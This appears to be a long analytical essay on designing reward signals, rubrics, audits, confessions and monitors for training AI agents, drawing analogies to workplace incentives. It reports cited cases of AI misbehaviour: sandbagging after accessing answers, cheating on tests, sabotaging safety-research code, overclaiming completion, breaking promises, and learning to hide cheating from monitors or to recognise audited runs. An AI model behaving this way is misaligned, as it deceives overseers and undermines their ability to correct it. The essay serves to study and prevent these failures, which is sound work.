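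Reports from users suggest that blatant gaming is a small part of what goes wrong with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. The classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports, and they may undercount gaming because users are much more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test that an agent has quietly weakened.

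Agents sometimes hide an advantage, as the phone factory's operators did when they wrote a steady 240 on the whiteboard. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This anecdote shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens.

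### Working for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent has learned a few tricks or a general tendency to please its grader, which cheating rates don't show. An agent that tries to please the grader and one that tries to please the user behave identically when the same behavior pleases both, so the experiment uses cases where the grader and the user favor different behavior.

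Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said, for instance, that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then follows the preference its own documents attributed to the grader, the model is probably trying to satisfy the grader. The documents had to cover both parties because, in early trials where they mentioned only one, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same.

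The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The way they settled conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

In a test of honesty, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

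| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when its documents said that the grader valued honesty, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made the late version look better. A call-centre agent who is polite only on scored calls has the same disposition, but she usually can't tell which calls are scored.

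This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a general strategy as well as narrow habits, but the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The versions without safety training are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues tried to match the documents in length, tone and variety, but they can't rule out that something about them favoured one side.

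Newer models show milder signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in around 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without tailoring its work to it.

### Fatigue

AI agents have no evident counterpart to fatigue, and a fresh copy of a model starts in the same state as the first. The physical part of the speed-safety tradeoff and the argument for rest breaks therefore don't carry over.

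Agents get less reliable on longer tasks, which can look like tiredness. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents planning trips broke more constraints when tasks were longer and when tools were unreliable. They failed more on the user's explicit requirements than on common sense, so they could produce a plausible itinerary that ignored what the traveller had asked for. A likely cause is that the instructions become a smaller part of a growing record of messages and results. If so, repeating the requirements should help agents but waiting should not, whereas a tired driver would probably benefit from a rest and not from repeated instructions.

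### Resentment

Frey's argument about distrust would carry over if monitoring made agents withhold effort or misbehave in areas that nobody monitored. A result from Anthropic looks similar at first. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sometimes sabotaging code intended for safety research.

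A resentful worker also misbehaves outside the area the employer controls, as Belot and Schröder's students may have done when they returned their coins late. But the causes differ. The students faced checks that implied they might be careless. Nobody had distrusted Anthropic's model, and its grader was, if anything, too lenient, since it rewarded cheating.

As one remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Resentment can't easily explain this change, because the tasks, the grader and the rewards stayed the same. A better explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break rules in general, and cheating no longer broke the rules once the instructions allowed it. Højmark and colleagues describe this remedy as partial, citing later work in which unwanted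 behaviour still spread.

Thiel and colleagues' account of weakened personal standards fits AI agents better than Frey's theory does, though they attribute the weakening to surveillance, not to rewards for cheating. Dirk Sliwka's suggestion that workers learn from an employer's rules how their colleagues behave also has a counterpart in Vaid's experiments, where agents could see a record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work.

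Some of the copying was agents learning a method, because the record showed them code that passed the faulty test. The acceptance label also mattered, since adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The influence of an accepted cheat faded when the agent lost its memory of the episode. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Misbehaviour that an agent learns in training doesn't fade this way, because every new copy starts with it.

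A real test for resentment would resemble Herz and Zihlmann's experiment with the lacrosse pictures. Researchers could impose a weak, distrustful rule on half of a group of identical agents, keep the task and reward the same for all of them, and compare the quality of the work that the rule doesn't cover. Models learn from human writing, including complaints about bosses, so they might imitate an offended worker. If they did, the effect should vary with how politely the rule was worded, even when the rule itself stayed the same.

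## Designing reward signals and monitors for long AI tasks

A developer who trains an agent on long tasks has to decide what to reward, how hard to train on that reward and what to check separately. Employers make similar choices when they set targets and inspect work, but a developer can test a design much more easily by training copies of one model under different rewards. Most of the published experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in commercial agents.

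### Finished outcomes or intermediate steps

At the Chinese phone factory, output rose when curtains stopped managers from watching how operators worked, while the computer kept counting finished units. This result favours rewarding outcomes rather than prescribed steps, because an employer who prescribes the steps can rule out a better method. But the line finished over 200 units an hour, so its workers soon knew how they were doing, whereas an AI agent might work for hours and get a single pass or fail.

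Suppose each step of a task has a 90% chance of going right and the task succeeds only if every step does. A 10-step task then succeeds 35% of the time, or about once in 3 attempts, and a 50-step task succeeds 0.5% of the time, or about once in 194. If the agent is rewarded only for the outcome, an attempt that fails at the last step gets no more reward than one that fails at the first. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows more generally that, with this kind of reward, the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate grows exponentially with the length of the task.

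One remedy is to reward verified progress. The method in *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on the unfinished work during training and credits the agent with the change in results. For example, a step that raises the number of passing checks from 8 to 11 out of 20 could receive a reward of 3/20. If steps that break checks lose credit, the agent can't gain extra reward by breaking something and repairing it. The agent can still choose its own way of doing the task.

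Another remedy is to have a model judge each step. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average of several judgements of each step to the outcome reward, and reports that this helps on long tasks. *Orchard* (2026) rewards coding agents for good practice, such as writing a test that reproduces a bug. These rewards can capture quality that the final tests miss, but they can also teach an agent to follow approved steps whether or not they help, as call-centre workers may do with a script. If the outcome and the step score both run from 0 to 1, a step scored 1 in a failed attempt gets the same total reward as a step scored 0 in a successful one.

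There is good evidence that frequent feedback helps agents finish long tasks, though the best form varies. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which small models did better with staged rewards and larger models learned faster from simpler rewards. However, agents that finish more tasks don't necessarily produce better work, and measures of verified progress miss anything the acceptance checks don't test.

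### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics let developers train models on work that has no single right answer, such as medical advice. They resemble the 20-item checklist in Bhave's call-centre study, where scores were almost unrelated to how customers felt at the end of the call.

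Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

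| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The model that graded answers during this training agreed with the leading models on 92% of criteria, so misreading the rubric can't explain most of the decline. The rubrics themselves are the likelier cause, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to faults it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, the judges were models, and the researchers trained each version only once.

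The balance between criteria matters too. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that the total score for chat answers rose during training while scores on the few criteria about conciseness fell. Their remedy sorts the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, compares answers on each dimension separately, and weights all dimensions equally, however many criteria each has. Late in training, this raised the average score on a separate chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5. The gain was about 2 points on medical questions, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

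Rubric criteria should not necessarily have equal weights, since a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence. No weighting can help dimensions that the rubric omits, and in Wang and Huang's model these are neglected most. To cover them, Xia and colleagues add a score from a model trained on general human preferences, after removing the part that the rubric scores already explain. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using criteria that a program can check where possible, and showing the judge only the evidence it needs.

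An easier remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that this raised late-training quality by 2 to 7 percentage points on science questions and by 0 to 3 on medical ones. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then raises the score less reliably, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well.

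### How hard to optimise

According to the multitask model, rewards for measured work should be weak when that work takes effort away from unmeasured work. For an AI model, the strength of the incentive depends partly on how long training continues.

Yang and colleagues show that when training continues too long, a model's score from the judge used in training can keep rising while its score from a stronger judge falls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and, every 20 steps, had both judges grade its answers to a separate set of test questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak by step 600.

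One judge's score fell while the other's rose, which is good evidence that the answers got worse. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the scores, but not their movement in opposite directions. A developer who watched only the training judge would have had no reason to stop.

Stopping training at the right time therefore takes a second measure. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which compares how the model writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. The two grow more alike while training is improving the model, and in all four main runs the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the reference judges' scores. That is only a rough guide, because the whole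 decline can happen over a few hundred steps.

Developers can also penalise a model for drifting far from its starting behaviour. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a bad score can do without fixing the score. The penalty may not limit the damage enough. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a model can exploit a score with only a small change from its starting behaviour.

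A limit on training also doesn't cover optimisation that happens elsewhere. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, this tends to select answers the scorer overrates, even though the model hasn't changed. Rewriting instructions can have the same effect. In an example from Wahi's earlier work, changing a prompt to adopt vocabulary that a judge scored highly raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

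*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising an incomplete score can still improve on current performance if the optimiser is constrained enough, but it doesn't establish how much constraint is enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, recommends combining limits on optimisation with better rewards, which is sensible because each is imperfect alone. The case for some limit is strong, but nobody can set it reliably from the training score.

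### Time and token limits

Companies limit how long agents work because computing costs money. They may cap the number of steps or penalize the agent for each token, a short piece of text about the size of a word. These limits act as pace quotas. Agents don't get tired, so the link between flexible time off and fewer injuries at Amazon doesn't justify giving them looser limits. But an agent short of steps can save some by not checking its work, just as a truck driver short of hours can save time by speeding.

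*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a small model trained on school maths with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. By step 50, average length had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. On those averages, the reward rose from 0.147 to 0.209, so the model scored higher while becoming less useful to anybody who wanted the answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a reward signal under which a short wrong answer could earn more than a long correct one, and the model learned to give wrong answers immediately. The damage from rewarding brevity may not show at first. According to *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), pressure on length mostly removes padding early in training but later pushes the model to think too little.

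These failures are avoidable. In *DLER* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA used a simple length cut-off and better training techniques to reduce output length by more than 70% while still beating the accuracy of earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy usually lost when outputs are shortened to poor training. In *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), Xiang, Blagden and colleagues penalized each token more heavily on problems the model usually solved and less on those it usually failed, an allowance for difficulty that the Amazon packer's card did not make for large orders. Their method halved the average output length without a significant drop in performance.

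Pace limits needn't harm accuracy, but accuracy is what these rewards measure. The risk that agents will skip unmeasured checks is less well studied. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* argues that a tight budget can force an agent to choose between failing a task and skipping verification, though its tests combine time pressure with other difficulties. One easy precaution is to reserve time for the final report. In the tasks released with *Signed RL Environments* (2026), an agent that runs out of steps is told that time is up and gets three more turns to describe what it did.

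### Rare, thorough audits

At the Shenzhen data-entry office, afternoon workers were a fifth as likely to be checked as morning workers but faced the same fine, so their expected deduction was a fifth as large. Fining them five times as much would have made the expected deductions equal. Most employers would hesitate to impose heavy fines that depend on luck. Using larger penalties to offset less frequent checks is more attractive in AI training because an agent doesn't need wages to live on.

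Consider a coding agent whose reward is its test score, T. Nobody measures how easy its code is to maintain, which is worth M. The developer now picks one run in five at random for a full review and gives the review five times the weight. The expected reward is

T + (1/5 × 5 × M) = T + M

The unmeasured part again counts at full weight, although the reviewer reads only a fifth of the code. With T = √a and M = √b, as in the earlier example, an agent that can't tell which runs will be reviewed does best by splitting its effort evenly, which is also the ideal split.

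**Noise.** Suppose maintainability scores average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer reviews one run in five at random. If reviewed runs earn five times their score and the others earn nothing for maintainability, that part of the reward has a standard deviation of 1.4, almost all of it due to which runs are picked. The developer can instead credit every run with 0.7 and, on reviewed runs, add five times the difference between the actual score and 0.7. This keeps the expected reward the same but reduces the standard deviation to 0.22, which is still more than twice the 0.1 that full review would give. Matching the precision of full review takes five times as many runs, so the developer does the same number of reviews and pays for more computing.

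In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits on two small models that were already cheating in about a quarter of their attempts. On arithmetic puzzles, they randomly audited 28% of the attempts that passed a weak check and scaled up the penalties to compensate. Cheating fell, but the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with better-targeted audits on the same budget. Models trained with audits of every passing attempt came within about two points of the targeted-audit models, so the loss seems to come from the randomness rather than from the goal of the audits.

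Part of the trouble comes from how the training algorithm handles rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that beat the group's average, after dividing each attempt's difference from that average by the group's spread. One enormous penalty widens the spread, which caps the penalty's own effect and makes every other attempt in the group look good, including cheats that nobody caught. The model therefore learns the wrong lesson on average, even though the expected reward is right. A second correction that avoids this problem still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11.5 points, so noise does harm even when the average lesson is right.

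The targeted audits started with problems where the fewest attempts had passed. If a cheat is the only one of 16 attempts to pass, the algorithm reinforces it nearly four times as strongly as it would if eight had passed, so catching it does more good. On programming problems, targeted audits brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. Random audits of single attempts, with the same penalty but without scaling it up, left cheating in 46% to 56% of attempts late in training.

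The size of the penalty also mattered. Li and colleagues scored a caught cheat below an ordinary failure, by the same margin that a success scored above one. When they instead scored it the same as an ordinary failure, auditing the problems with the fewest passes did no better than auditing random problems.

If the reviewer passes a fifth of poor code and fails a tenth of good code, good work improves the chance of passing by 70 percentage points instead of 100. The effective weight on maintainability drops to 0.7, which reduces the value in the example by only 1.5%. A larger multiplier on the review score would restore the weight. Errors that an agent can deliberately induce are much worse. If the reviewer mistakes long comments for clear code, the agent will write long comments, and multiplying the review score by five also multiplies the reward for writing them.

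Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of graders suggests how much the choice of grader matters. Judged against a panel of three leading models, GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.1% of all criteria on science answers, while the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8%. Both rates come from answers by a model not yet trained against either grader. As the model trained against GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of its newly earned credits, up to 75%.

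The calculation fails if the agent knows which runs the reviewer will read. The agent would then neglect maintainability on the four runs in five that the reviewer skips and overdo it on the one that gets read.

| Situation | Effort on maintainability | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | None | 29% |
| Unpredictable, accurate reviews | 50% | None |
| Unpredictable reviews with the errors above | 33% | 1.5% |
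| Agent recognises reviewed runs | 96% on reviewed runs, none on others | 27% |

In the last row, reviews have almost no benefit, even though the reviewer sees very maintainable code. The safest precaution is to choose which runs to review after they end, as Li and colleagues did, so that nothing during a run can reveal the choice. An agent could still learn that some kinds of task get reviewed more often. This is a reasonable worry because the later versions of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiments sided more with what they believed the grader wanted, though those experiments didn't test audits.

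Random audits also have to cover everything that matters. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), more cheating remained when the fixed set of audited cases had covered less of it at the start. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) extends audits to agents that work for one person over months, and gives the agents more computing power and authority when their verified results are good. The full scheme reduced the rate of gaming from 33.3% to 11.5% in a simulation, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives. In a separate experiment with real language models, merely describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

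The arithmetic for audits is sound, and Li and colleagues provide good evidence that well-placed audits can stop blatant cheating. But they assumed a reliable checker and used short problems. Reviewing maintainability would be slower and more open to dispute, so it is much less certain that audits would protect quality on long projects.

### Rewarding an honest report of failure

Like the operators who faked the phone factory's hourly figures, an agent has a reason to lie if admitting failure earns nothing and falsely claiming success sometimes earns full marks. The harder the task, the more work the agent avoids by falsely claiming to have finished it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents often leave work incomplete and commonly give a misleading account of it.

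Rewarding honest reports of failure could help, but the reward has to fall within a range. Suppose success earns 1 and a false claim of success fools the grader 20% of the time. An honest report of failure must then earn more than 0.2, or the agent does better by lying. If real attempts at a manageable task succeed 70% of the time, the report must also earn less than 0.7, or the agent does better by giving up at once and reporting failure. Penalising false claims that the grader catches widens the range. With a penalty of 0.25, lying earns nothing on average, so even a small reward for honesty is enough.

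Experiments support the upper limit. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied systems that give a guaranteed reward for an unchecked answer and a larger one for an answer that passes a check. In one version, a model could try a maths problem or say "I don't know" and take the guaranteed reward. Across seven conditions, no model ended up always taking the guaranteed reward when attempts had a higher average reward at the start. When attempts started with a lower average, models usually ended up always saying "I don't know", unless training improved their attempts quickly enough to make trying worthwhile.

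They also found that a reward for admitting problems can be too large. Two models inspected programs and could either declare a program correct, for a guaranteed reward, or report a bug and prove it with an example. When the reward for a bug report was on average three times the guaranteed reward, the models declared only about half of the correct programs correct. When it was twice the guaranteed reward, they did about as well as before training. A developer who sets the reward for reporting failure too high could likewise end up with agents that report failure on tasks they have finished.

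*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that avoids part of this problem by separating the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. After finishing a task, the model writes a second report, the confession, which earns reward only for honesty. Admitting to a cheat doesn't reduce the reward the model got for cheating, so it has little to gain from hiding the cheat.

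The grader of confessions can make mistakes, but honesty still earns more reward on average if the grader accepts lies half the time and honest confessions more than half the time. Honest confessions should be fairly easy to recognise, because the model can point to what it did wrong. In one experiment, a weak judge graded answers that had to follow rules about the number of words in each sentence. The model learned tricks such as writing "(12)" after a sentence that should have had 12 words but didn't, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

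These are promising results from the method's own developers. Confessions did less well when a model had failed through confusion rather than on purpose, and they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. They also come after the damage is done, so a confession that an agent deleted a shared folder is useful but doesn't restore the folder.

### Checking the dimensions nobody rewards

Officers were already recording unsafe driving before truck drivers were required to use logging devices, so Scott and colleagues could check whether the mandate led to more of it. A developer can make the same kind of comparison by testing several unrewarded qualities of an AI's work before and after changing the reward.

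In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), Zeng, Chen and colleagues evaluated methods that shorten a model's reasoning. People usually judge such methods by accuracy and tokens saved, but the researchers also tested safety, performance in 29 languages and whether the model admits that the text provided doesn't answer a question. The table shows their results for one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | Multilingual accuracy | Admits there is no answer |
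|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1, trained to control its length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| Told to "be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip, which drops tokens | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained to be brief and safe | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

L1 improved two of the four measures and worsened the other two, so an average would have hidden the loss of safety. With 400 harmful requests in the test, a fall of 10 percentage points is about three times the standard error, while falls of 3 or 4 points could be chance. On a smaller model, the same method barely changed safety but cut honest admissions from 51.0% to 34.6%, so checking one model is a poor substitute for checking the next.

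A before-and-after comparison can't show that the new reward caused the change, because any further training might have caused it. The developer should also train a copy for just as long under the old reward as a control, like the large carriers in the truck study. The developer should list the qualities to test in advance, so that nobody can choose the flattering ones afterwards. Asking some reviewers for an overall opinion without a list also helps, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline that their rubrics missed this way.

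This is one of the best-supported of these design choices. It works whatever the cause of the displacement, and it has already exposed losses that the usual measures missed. It requires little beyond the tests themselves, but it can't detect a loss in a quality that no test or reviewer checks.

### Keeping detection separate from reward

Developers who find a good test will be tempted to add it to the reward. Sometimes they should, but the test then becomes less useful for detecting problems. Before the test is added, a high score mostly reflects good work, because the model hasn't been trained to raise the score in other ways. Training on the test reinforces anything that raises the score, including behaviour unrelated to good work.

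Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer penalises every flagged run, and training eliminates the kinds of cheating the monitor can recognise. The agent now cheats in only 10 runs, which is a large improvement, but the monitor catches none of them. It would still report zero if the remaining kinds of cheating later grew to 200 runs. Penalising a model for what a monitor reads can also teach the model to hide its cheating from the monitor.

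Watching the training score more closely doesn't show whether a model is becoming more correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* includes cases in which rising and falling correctness can produce identical training records, and only information from outside the reward can distinguish them. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge provided such information, although they kept it out of training because of its cost. The secret inspectors in Fujian also provided it, since their findings didn't affect workers' pay. Barak and colleagues apply the same idea by rewarding a model's confession for honesty but not its written reasoning, so each can be used to check the other.

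Holding a measure back from training never shields it completely from optimisation. A developer who trains 50 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best held-back score has optimised against that score too, though much less intensively than training would. Wahi also counts such selection as optimisation. Using the held-back measure sparingly and replacing its questions from time to time should slow its decline in reliability.

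The coding agent's reviews have this problem too. Since reviews of one run in five feed into the reward, rising review scores could mean better code or code that suits the reviewer. The developer could have a different reviewer score another one run in fifty and keep those scores out of training. If the first reviewer's scores kept rising while the second's fell, the developer would know to stop training and find out what the first reviewer had been rewarding.
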